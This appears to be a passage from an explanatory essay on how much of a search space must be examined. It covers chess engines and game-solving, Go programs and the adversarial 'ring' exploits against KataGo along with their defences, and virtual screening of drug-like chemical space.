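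The best case is easy to work out for a tree with b moves at each turn and an even depth of d half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). Let v be the true value. To prove that White can get at least v, the program needs one good move at each of White's turns but must examine every reply by Black, which leads to b^(d/2) final positions. To prove that White can't get more than v, it needs every move by White but only one good reply each time, which is another b^(d/2). The two proofs share one final position, so the total is

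$$2b^{d/2} - 1$$

instead of b^d. For the small tree above, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. For Shannon's tree, it cuts 10^120 games to about 2 × 10^60. With perfect ordering, a program can search about twice as deep for the same effort, but it still can't get anywhere near the end of the game.

Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance. Programs approximate it by searching one half-move deep, then two, then three, and using each search to order the moves for the next. The shallow searches take little computation compared with the deepest one.

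### Estimates, memory and guesses

Some games have an exact formula for who is winning. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the size of each pile in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against perfect play. Nobody knows a formula like this for chess, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one.

An approximate formula for scoring positions, called an evaluation function, is good enough for strong play. Shannon's example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Such a formula fails badly in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single move. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow captures until the position was quiet before scoring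 it. Modern programs mostly use neural networks as evaluation functions. The developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source program, trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions.

Programs also save work by remembering positions. White can reach the same position by advancing the queen's pawn and the pawn beside it in either order. A transposition table stores the results of earlier searches so that the program needn't repeat them.

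Skipping moves that merely look bad is the riskiest way to reduce the search. Shannon distinguished programs that examine every move to a fixed depth (type A) from those that follow only promising lines (type B). According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms favoured type A. Most programs today are closer to type A but also search selectively.

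It is possible to estimate how much they skip. Stockfish's developers publish the number of positions that each version visits in a standard benchmark, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) gives 2,668,754 for a version from February 2026. The benchmark searches about 50 positions to a nominal depth of 13 half-moves, so each search visits some 53,000. The effective branching factor, meaning the number of moves per turn that would produce a plain tree of this size, is

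$$53{,}000^{1/13} \approx 2.3.$$

A full tree with 30 moves per turn would have 1.6 × 10^19 final positions at that depth. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering would still need to examine about 2 × 10^10 of them, which corresponds to a branching factor of about 6. Stockfish examines far fewer. The transposition table explains some of the difference, but most of it must come from skipping or shortening lines that Stockfish guesses are unimportant. The depth is therefore only nominal, since Stockfish cuts unpromising lines short and extends critical ones.

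### How strong the programs are

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for its rival Leela Chess Zero in April 2026. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882. Humans and computers are rated on separate scales, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but Stockfish 18 was stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. Stockfish 19 improved on it by up to 44 points.

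On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second. In three minutes, this comes to 90 billion, or about one in every 5 × 10^33 legal positions.

Searching more makes a program stronger, but each doubling takes as much computation as all the search before it. Uski's *SMP SF Formula* quotes a test from before Stockfish had a neural network, in which a copy running on eight processor threads played a copy running on one. The eight-thread copy won 476 games, drew 521 and lost three, a gain of about 179 Elo points over three doublings, or 60 per doubling. The Elo gain per doubling is larger in very short searches and smaller in long ones. With a branching factor of 2.3, a doubling lets the program search less than one half-move deeper.

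Better software can replace some of this computation. Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The number of possible chess positions did not change, so the improvement came from using the structure of the game better.

### Playing without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how well a program could play chess without looking ahead. The researchers took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these 15 billion estimates. To choose a move, the network scored each legal move and picked the best, which took about 30 evaluations.

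It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorized the answers.

The network still relied on search done in advance, since its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. Search during play also helped. In the same researchers' tournament, a version of Leela was rated 2418 without search and 2858 when it could examine 400 continuations per move.

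Later networks have become better at playing without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from Leela's developers, describes one that recognizes a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down, and finds the only move that draws. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another Leela network, trained on games against itself, that reaches grandmaster level with one pass through the network per move. The study's own match, a 5–0 win over a human rated a little above 2100, is weak evidence for that level because grandmasters are far stronger.

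### Solving a game

In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing "automaton" must have a person hidden inside because it sometimes lost. Poe was right about the person, but Shannon pointed out that his argument wrongly assumes a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally.

Chess programs do not solve chess, either weakly or strongly. Weakly solving a game means proving its result under perfect play and finding a strategy that achieves that result from the starting position. The strategy needs only one good move at each of the player's turns, but it must answer every move the opponent could make, including terrible ones. Strongly solving a game means finding the result of every position that can arise.

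Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw, after a project that began in 1989. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the start of the game until every line of play the proof needed reached one of these positions. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, or about one in five million of all checkers positions. The program used heuristic scores to decide where to look first, but the finished proof doesn't rely on them, so a wrong score made the search longer without making the result less certain.

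*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello is also a draw. Takizawa listed nearly three million positions from early in the game, used a strong Othello program to guess their results, and picked 2,587 that would together prove a draw if the guesses were right. Takizawa then confirmed all 2,587 guesses by solving 1.5 billion later positions, which required examining 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

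| Game | Positions | Square root of that number | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 2.2 × 10^22 | not solved |

In the discussion under Tromp's post, the programmer Ronald de Man applies the alpha-beta formula to the number of chess positions and estimates that a proof would have to examine at least about 4.4 × 10^22 positions. He calls this very rough, because the formula is meant for trees and assumes that the program always guesses the best move. The proofs for checkers and Othello examined about 4,500 and 15,000 times the square root of each game's number of positions. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would have to examine between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 positions.

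Two games are weak evidence for a pattern. The fastest machine running Stockfish would also need at least six billion years to search 10^26 positions, though the Bitcoin network computes that many hashes in just over a day. A chess position takes more work than a hash, and mining chips can't play chess, but the comparison suggests that solving chess is not physically impossible.

### Tablebases

Chess has so far been solved only for endgames, using tablebases that give the result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. The program that builds a tablebase starts with all the checkmates and works backward. It marks a position as won if any legal move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats these two steps to find longer wins, and when it finds no more, the remaining positions are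 draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, whose results are already in earlier tables.

The complete set of seven-piece tablebases covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions. It took five months to generate and fills 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. There are about 90 times as many eight-piece positions.

Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece endgame tables, covering positions where a white and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so the builders could leave out many other tables. The set covers only 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. One such position comes from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that only one move would have drawn.

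In May 2026, de Man, writing as syzygy, released a program that can in principle build the full set of eight-piece tablebases on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). The files would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and de Man doesn't expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030.

This perfect knowledge adds little to a program's strength. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, reports tests in which tablebases with up to six pieces added only about 10 to 20 points to an older version of Stockfish.

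### Wins that nobody can explain

Tablebases also contain positions where the usual heuristics are nearly useless. In one seven-piece ending, a queen and knight face a rook, bishop and knight, and the winning side needs 517 moves to force a decisive capture. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives 584 moves as the longest win found with eight pieces. Rocky64 writes in *Eight-piece tablebases* that the solution to an earlier eight-piece record, a win in 400 moves, "defies human understanding and engine analysis".

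For hundreds of moves, no piece leaves the board and nobody can identify a plan in the moves. There is also little for an evaluation function to measure. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a won position that an engine at full power rated as only slightly better for the winning side. Even with a branching factor of 2.3, a forward search through 517 moves by each side would visit more than 10^370 positions.

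Solving these positions still doesn't resemble key search. The result of each position follows from the results of the positions one move away, so a program can solve the seven-piece ending by working backwards through a set of only 4 × 10^14 positions. Wrong keys have no known links of this kind to the right one.

The long wins may also have a pattern that nobody has noticed, as 13 rounds of the cipher LEA did. Endgames as a whole are certainly far from random. The seven-piece tables take up only about 0.35 bits per position, which would be impossible if wins, draws and losses were scattered at random.

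## What do Go programs' strength and their exploitable blunders show about learned search?

The methods that made computers strong at chess worked badly in Go, and no program beat a top Go professional without a handicap until 2016. Go programs have since become far stronger than any human, although they examine an even smaller fraction of the possible positions than chess programs do. But they lose to a trick that beginners can easily learn to stop.

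### Counting Go positions

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group. An empty point next to a group is called a liberty, and the opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172. Tromp's exact count of the legal arrangements, which MathWorld dates to 20 January 2016, is about 2.08 × 10^170, or roughly 1.2 per cent of the total.

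Tromp could only estimate the number of chess positions by sampling, but Go's simpler rules allow an exact count by dynamic programming, as Tromp (2016) explains. The program fills in the board point by point and keeps a record of the colours along the boundary between the finished and unfinished parts, which stones are connected, and which groups still need a liberty. Partial boards with the same record have the same possible completions, so the program stores only the number of boards for each record instead of listing the positions.

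The usual estimate of the number of possible Go games assumes 250 legal moves per turn for 150 turns, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360. This figure is only a convention. *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016) points out that only upper and lower bounds on the number of legal games are known. When Tromp (2016) announced the number of Go positions in *Number of Go positions computed at last*, one reader asked whether it gave any clue to how hard Go would be to solve. The number certainly didn't indicate how hard Go would be to play well. Less than two months later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

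### Why the chess methods failed

With 250 moves per turn in Go, even an alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering does about 16 times as much work for each extra half-move, compared with five or six times in chess. The lack of a good evaluation function was a bigger problem. Counting pieces is little use because all stones are alike and a group's survival may depend on a distant stone that becomes important dozens of moves later. Extending the search until the position is quiet doesn't help much either, because several fights can stay unresolved for most of the game.

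From 2006, programmers tried replacing the evaluation function with random play. To judge a position, the program finished the game many times with random moves and counted the wins. This gave sensible averages but missed precise sequences of moves, and extra computing power improved play only slowly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) quotes ratings for one such program, Pachi. On a six-core computer it reached 2-dan, a good amateur rank. A cluster of 64 machines, with perhaps 200 times as much search, raised it only to 3-dan or 4-dan.

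### How two networks guide the search

AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value network estimates who is winning. Later programs, such as AlphaZero and the open-source KataGo, combine them into one network with two outputs and do without random play. They use the network to build a tree of positions, in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

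1. Starting from the current position, the program picks the move with the highest score under the formula below.
2. It does the same for the opponent's reply, from the opponent's point of view, and continues down the tree until it reaches a new position.
3. It adds this position to the tree and runs the network on it once.
4. It updates the average value of every position along the path, then starts again from the top.

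Each pass is called a visit. After a fixed number of visits, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. The score of a move is

$$\bar V + \alpha\, p\, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+m},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average value of the positions examined after that move, p is its policy probability, m is the number of visits it has received, n is the total for all moves from the same position, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours but the search has not yet examined much. Here is an invented example with α = 1 and 100 visits so far.

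| Move | Policy probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.405 |

The next visit goes to B. If the averages stayed the same, C would not get a second visit until total visits reached roughly 90,000. This keeps the program from wasting time on hundreds of bad moves, but if C is the only winning move and both networks misjudge it, the search may take a very long time to correct them.

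The search usually chooses better moves than the policy network alone because it considers what happens next. Self-play training uses this difference: as the program plays against itself, the policy network learns to predict the search's visit counts, and the value network learns to predict the winner. The improved networks then guide a better search, which produces better training data. AlphaZero started from random play. AlphaGo first learned from human games but went beyond them, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes its "Move 37" against Lee as defying centuries of conventional wisdom.

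### How few positions the programs examine

AlphaZero made about 16,000 visits a second, or nearly a million a minute. KataGo needs far fewer to beat humans. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the strongest version from mid-2022 played like a weak professional, and that with somewhat more than 128 visits per move it played better than any human.

Training involves much more search than a single game, but still covers almost none of the legal positions. The same version of KataGo trained on about 57 million games, mostly with between 100 and 1,500 visits per move. That comes to at most about 10^13 positions, or fewer than one in 10^157 of the legal ones.

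Learning Go also takes less computation than it used to, although the board is the same size. ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero, took thousands of graphics processors two weeks to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook it after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors. Volunteers have continued the training since, and KataGo's website announced another "very strong" network in April 2026.

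### The opponent that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, to find out whether a program this strong still had serious weaknesses. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internals. In its tree search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

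The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the literal scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

The new adversary starts by placing a small, apparently doomed group of stones. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, which the adversary then slowly surrounds. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it typically plays elsewhere while its value network estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. This estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

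KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to an adversary trained to beat it, even though it used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and less than 2 per cent as many games. But the adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs and ranked at about novice level on a public server.

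Humans can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

The weakness wasn't entirely new. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, says it was discovered around 2020 or 2021 and recalls finding it in every other program tested. But knowing that KataGo misjudged rings did not by itself provide a method for forcing it to build one.

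Extra search corrects only some of these blunders. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a right move in eight when given 500,000. But adversaries trained against deeper search set longer traps. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits on each.

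### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. Within a year, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries. One used a slightly different ring, and another used a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. Normally it could take one stone back, but the adversary arranges the board so that the rule against repeating positions forbids this. The developer added both attacks to the training, which stopped them almost completely, but a third adversary then won with a larger ring.

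The second defence automated this arms race. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to new ones. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it might misjudge a large ring. The transformer won two out of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness.

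| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| More positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Small stones-inside group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
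| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer had little training and the total includes the original adversary's training. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The elongated ring, for instance, won only 4 per cent of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. Still, Pelrine repeated several of the new attacks by hand, and found the transformer, with 65,536 visits, the easiest to beat. KataGo's May 2026 release notes list experimental support for training transformers, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect that transformers alone will fix the problem.

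### Blind spots and structure

A learned heuristic works on positions like those it has seen and can fail badly on others. Large rings are rare in normal play. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot, so when a player leaves a ring in danger, its opponent usually fails to exploit the mistake and training doesn't correct the networks. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and consider self-play a likely one. More of the same training doesn't necessarily help, since their transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger.

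A comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, suggests that the attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. The longer traps set for deeper searches support this explanation, but it is incomplete, because the network also misjudged the ring itself. In one 11×11 position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

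However, the adversary also had to search an enormous space, and it succeeded after about a million games. It could do so because it learned even from games it lost, and it could practise on weaker versions of KataGo before facing the strongest. Blind trial would not have worked. The researchers tried random moves, moves along the edge, spirals and copying the opponent against KataGo with the passing rule fixed, and almost none of these attacks ever won.

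The weaknesses also have a lot in common. All nine rounds of the arms race produced variations on the ring, and the original adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, without practising against it. Humans can learn the idea from a few games. Attackers may not need to train an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, not specific to Go, that keeps a diverse set of situations and varies them to find ones in which a trained agent fails.

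The blunders are therefore poor evidence that some Go positions can only be solved by exhaustive search, because an amateur can judge a ring of stones correctly in seconds. KataGo failed to learn a learnable regularity, and a search aimed at beating KataGo rather than playing good Go found it with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo.

### What average strength leaves out

Ratings measure how well a program does against typical opponents. Exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply to the other's strategy, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the exploitability of a Go program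 that plays both colours equally often is

$$e = w - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where w is the win rate of the best possible opponent. A perfect player has e = 0, and a player that some opponent can beat every time has e = 0.5. Nobody can calculate w for Go, but any adversary gives a lower limit. The 97.3 per cent win rate means that KataGo with 4,096 visits had an exploitability of at least 0.473. By this measure it was almost as bad as a program can be, while being much stronger than any human.

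Programs have not reliably mastered even small boards. KataGo's developer calls 8×8 Go only "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved". A 9×9 board allows 4.4 × 10^38 arrangements, about as many as there are AES-128 keys. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that some evaluations changed a great deal between the 2024 and 2026 editions of the books.

A strong but unproven player lacks the guarantee that comes with solving a game such as checkers, where the guaranteed result holds against foolish moves as well as good ones. KataGo learned mostly from moves it would play itself, and the adversary beat it with moves that no good player would choose.

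## How much of drug-like chemical space must be searched to find a useful molecule?

The search for a drug usually starts with a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a small molecule that binds to the protein and changes its function. Unlike KataGo, they face no adversary steering them towards mistakes, and many different molecules may be good enough. Chemists call the set of all candidates chemical space, and their estimates of its size range from 10^23 to 10^180 molecules.

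### Counting molecules that nobody has made

The usual estimate of 10^60 drug-like molecules comes from a 1996 footnote by Bohacek and colleagues, who considered molecules of up to 30 carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur atoms, not counting hydrogen. Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek (2013), in *Estimation of the size of drug-like chemical space based on GDB-17 data*, explain that the estimate comes from multiplying about 10^23 straight chains by about 10^40 ways of adding branches and rings. The product is actually 10^63, which some chemists quote instead.

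Polishchuk and colleagues consider the figure too high, because many of these molecules would be too strained or crowded to exist. They started from a computer-generated list that leaves such molecules out, and fitted a formula for the number of molecules C with n atoms:

$$\log_{10} C = 0.584\, n \log_{10} n + 0.356.$$

By one estimate, there are 10^33 drug-like molecules with up to 36 atoms, a cutoff that matches a common weight limit for drugs taken by mouth. Counting different spatial arrangements of the same bonds separately would raise this to about 10^36.

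The estimates of 10^33 and 10^60 differ mainly in which arrangements of atoms they count as realistic. Their size limits don't explain the gap, since the formula behind the lower estimate gives only about 10^26 for 30 atoms, Bohacek's limit. A weakness of the lower estimate is that it extrapolates to 36 atoms from molecules with 11 or fewer.

Complete lists exist only for small molecules. One, GDB-17, contains 166.4 billion molecules of up to 17 atoms, but Bühlmann and Reymond (2020), in *ChEMBL-Likeness Score and Database GDBChEMBL*, consider most of them too complex to make. Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026), in *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database*, estimate that even with much tighter limits on complexity, there are 32 trillion molecules of up to 20 atoms. In a sample of 12 billion, they found 181 million made of exactly the same atoms as the antidepressant venlafaxine but joined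 differently.

Chemists can also search catalogues of molecules that a supplier has never made but expects to be able to make. The best known is Enamine's REAL Space. BioSolveIT's *Enamine’s REAL Space September 2025 Update* (2025) reports that 172 chemical reactions and 192,487 ingredients gave 83 billion molecules. According to BioSolveIT's *REAL Space*, the catalogue reached 113.7 billion in October 2026, up from about 650 million in 2018. It fits into a file of a few hundred megabytes because the file stores ingredients and recipes instead of finished molecules. Chemspace (2026) now sells access to a larger Enamine catalogue with trillions of molecules. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest catalogues at over 4 trillion.

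| Collection or estimate | What it includes | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| REAL Space | Molecules that Enamine offers to make | 1.1 × 10^11 |
| GDB-17 | Full list, up to 17 atoms | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Largest catalogues | Molecules made to order | over 4 × 10^12 |
| GDB-20 | Up to 20 atoms, simpler shapes only | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Ertl's estimate | A known core with two or three known side groups | 10^23 |
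| Polishchuk and colleagues | Stable molecules, up to 36 atoms | 10^33 |
| Bohacek's estimate | Up to 30 atoms, few restrictions | 10^60 |

Even a catalogue of 4 trillion molecules is thousands of times smaller than the set of DES keys, and machines could search that set in the 1990s. But Enamine takes about four weeks to make a molecule, and about one attempt in five fails.

### The effect of having many answers

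When M of the N candidates work, testing them in random order takes (N + 1)/(M + 1) tests on average to find one, as in the guessing game. If M is large, this is almost exactly 1/p, where p = M/N is the fraction of candidates that work, so the size of the space matters only through p. If one molecule in 1,000 works, the chemist needs 1,000 tests on average, whether the catalogue contains a billion molecules or 10^60. The chance that t tests all fail is $(1-p)^t$, so a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3/p tests.

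In a key search, only one of the N keys is correct, so p is 1/N. Making the key one bit longer halves p, but doubling a chemical catalogue leaves p unchanged if the new molecules are as likely to be useful as the old ones.

### Measuring p

*Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that gives an estimate of p for a real protein. The experiment used docking, in which a program fits a molecule into a three-dimensional model of the protein and scores how well it binds. The scores are often wrong because docking uses fast approximations to the forces between atoms.

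Lyu and colleagues first targeted AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy certain antibiotics. The program docked 99 million molecules, trying each in about 4,000 orientations and 280 shapes per orientation. The team chose 51 high-scoring molecules that did not resemble known inhibitors. Enamine successfully made 44 of them, and five inhibited AmpC, a hit rate of 11 per cent.

The second target was D4, a receptor for the brain chemical dopamine. Docking 138 million molecules took 43,563 processor-hours, or about one second per molecule. This time the researchers tested molecules with good, middling and bad scores, to see how well the scores predicted binding. Of 549 molecules, 122 bound to the receptor in the first test. The hit rate was about 24 per cent among the best-scoring molecules, fell to 12 per cent in the middle of the range and reached zero among the worst.

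Multiplying each hit rate by the number of molecules with similar scores gives an estimate of 453,000 binders in the whole library. This makes p about 1 in 305, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 1 in 730 to 1 in 130. Finding a binder would take about 305 tests if molecules were chosen at random, but takes about four if the top-scoring ones are tested. Docking therefore reduced the laboratory work by a factor of about 70, even though three-quarters of the top-scoring molecules tested did not bind.

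Blind trial would also have been practical, since the usual limit for direct laboratory screening is about 2 million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*, far more than 305. However, the estimate of p includes many weak binders, and p falls to about 1 in 870 for molecules that bind at a tenth of the concentration. The estimate also covers only one receptor and one catalogue, and nobody has measured p for the 10^33 or 10^60 molecules that no catalogue contains.

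### Whether larger libraries help

If chemists tested molecules at random, a larger library would be no better than a smaller one with the same p. With docking, the larger library can be better, because the top 200 molecules out of 13 billion should score higher than the top 200 out of 99 million. This helps only if differences among the very highest scores still help predict which molecules are useful.

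Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521. The hit rate was twice that of the 2019 screen, and the inhibitors were more potent. Mailhot and colleagues then searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules. Because AmpC binds almost only negatively charged molecules, they docked only the library's 360 million negatively charged molecules and tested 241 of the best-scoring ones. Of these, 106 (44 per cent) inhibited AmpC by the loose standard of the 2019 study.

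The rise in hit rate from 11 to 44 per cent probably overstates the benefit of a larger library. The 2019 figure comes from only 44 tests, while Liu and colleagues found that hit rates stabilise only after several hundred. The researchers had also learned more about AmpC between the studies. A better comparison uses 187 high-scoring molecules from each of the two libraries, which contain 1.7 and 13.2 billion molecules. The larger library yielded 27 fairly strong inhibitors and the smaller one 11, and the larger library's best inhibitor was about four times as potent as the smaller one's. Some of Mailhot's co-authors work for Enamine or Chemspace, which sell these molecules, but the larger library's advantage held at every potency level they examined.

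Larger libraries also contain more molecules that score well only because the scoring function is wrong. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* describes molecules that "cheat the scoring function" and take up more of the top ranks as a library grows. In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, hit rates are highest at around the top 1 in 100,000, and these false leads start to appear when the selection is narrower than the top 1 in a million. The adversary exploited errors in KataGo's value network in a similar way, although here nobody is trying to fool the program.

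### Scoring the parts before the whole

Catalogue molecules consist of two or three building blocks, and a program can use this to avoid docking most of them. Imagine a catalogue that joins any of 1,000 A pieces to any of 1,000 B pieces and any of 1,000 C pieces, making a billion molecules. The program first docks the 1,000 A pieces, with small caps where the other pieces would go. It keeps the best ten and docks each with all 1,000 B pieces. Then it keeps the best ten pairs and docks each with all 1,000 C pieces. The total is

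$$1{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 21{,}000$$

dockings instead of a billion, a saving of nearly 48,000 times.

V-SYNTHES works this way. *V-synthes2* (Nazarova, Sadybekov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that covers 36 billion molecules by docking 1.8 million capped fragments and about 2 million whole molecules. That is about one docking for every 9,500 molecules covered, and a full search costs a few hundred dollars of computer time. *Protein Structure-Based Organic Chemistry-Driven Ligand Design from Ultralarge Chemical Spaces* (Sindt, Seyller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that docks the ingredients separately and then joins those that lie in suitable positions.

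A codebreaker can't do the same with AES, because half of the correct key gives no better result than half of a wrong one. A fragment's score helps predict the score of the whole molecule, but not always. The fragment may sit where there is no room for the next piece, so V-SYNTHES2 measures the free space around each attachment point. Adding a piece can also make the molecule flip over. In the small pocket of the light-sensing protein rhodopsin, only about 40 per cent of three-piece molecules kept the fragment's position, compared with about 90 per cent of two-piece molecules.

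In laboratory tests, the original V-SYNTHES had a hit rate of 33 per cent on a cannabinoid receptor. *Targeting ion channels with ultra-large library screening for hit discovery* reports that this was twice the rate for standard docking. V-SYNTHES2 had lower hit rates on two harder targets: 16 per cent (19 of 117 molecules) on cPLA2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, and 5 per cent (two of 40) on a receptor for the hormone angiotensin.

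### Learning what to dock

Programs can also use docking results to choose which molecules to dock next. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens* (2025), Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues dock a million molecules and train a classifier on the scores to pick promising candidates from billions. In active learning, the program repeats this cycle, retraining its model after each batch. One such program, described in *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning*, found 89.3 per cent of the 50,000 best-scoring molecules in the 2019 AmpC library after docking a small fraction of it.

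Mailhot's method, ChemSTEP, needs no training. It relies on the tendency of similar molecules to behave alike:

1. The program docks a random sample of the library.
2. It chooses up to 100 high-scoring molecules that differ as much as possible from one another, called beacons.
3. It finds the million or so undocked molecules most similar to any beacon, and docks them.
4. It picks new beacons from the results and repeats.

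On the AmpC library of 13.2 billion molecules, ChemSTEP found about 75 per cent of the top-scoring molecules after docking 0.1 per cent of the library, and 92 per cent after docking 0.5 per cent. The docking figures exclude most of the random sample, which was 1 per cent of the library, but the sample need not grow as libraries do. The search can also reach molecules far from where it started by moving in small steps. In one case, it found an inhibitor about a hundred times as potent as a known 40-micromolar one. The library contained 55,869 molecules more similar to the known inhibitor than the new one was, so a search by similarity alone would probably have missed it.

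The 75 and 92 per cent figures measure agreement with docking, so even a perfect score would reproduce all of docking's mistakes. The laboratory results are more encouraging, since molecules that ChemSTEP found early were at least as likely to work as later ones. It usually found the most potent inhibitor by about the fifth round.

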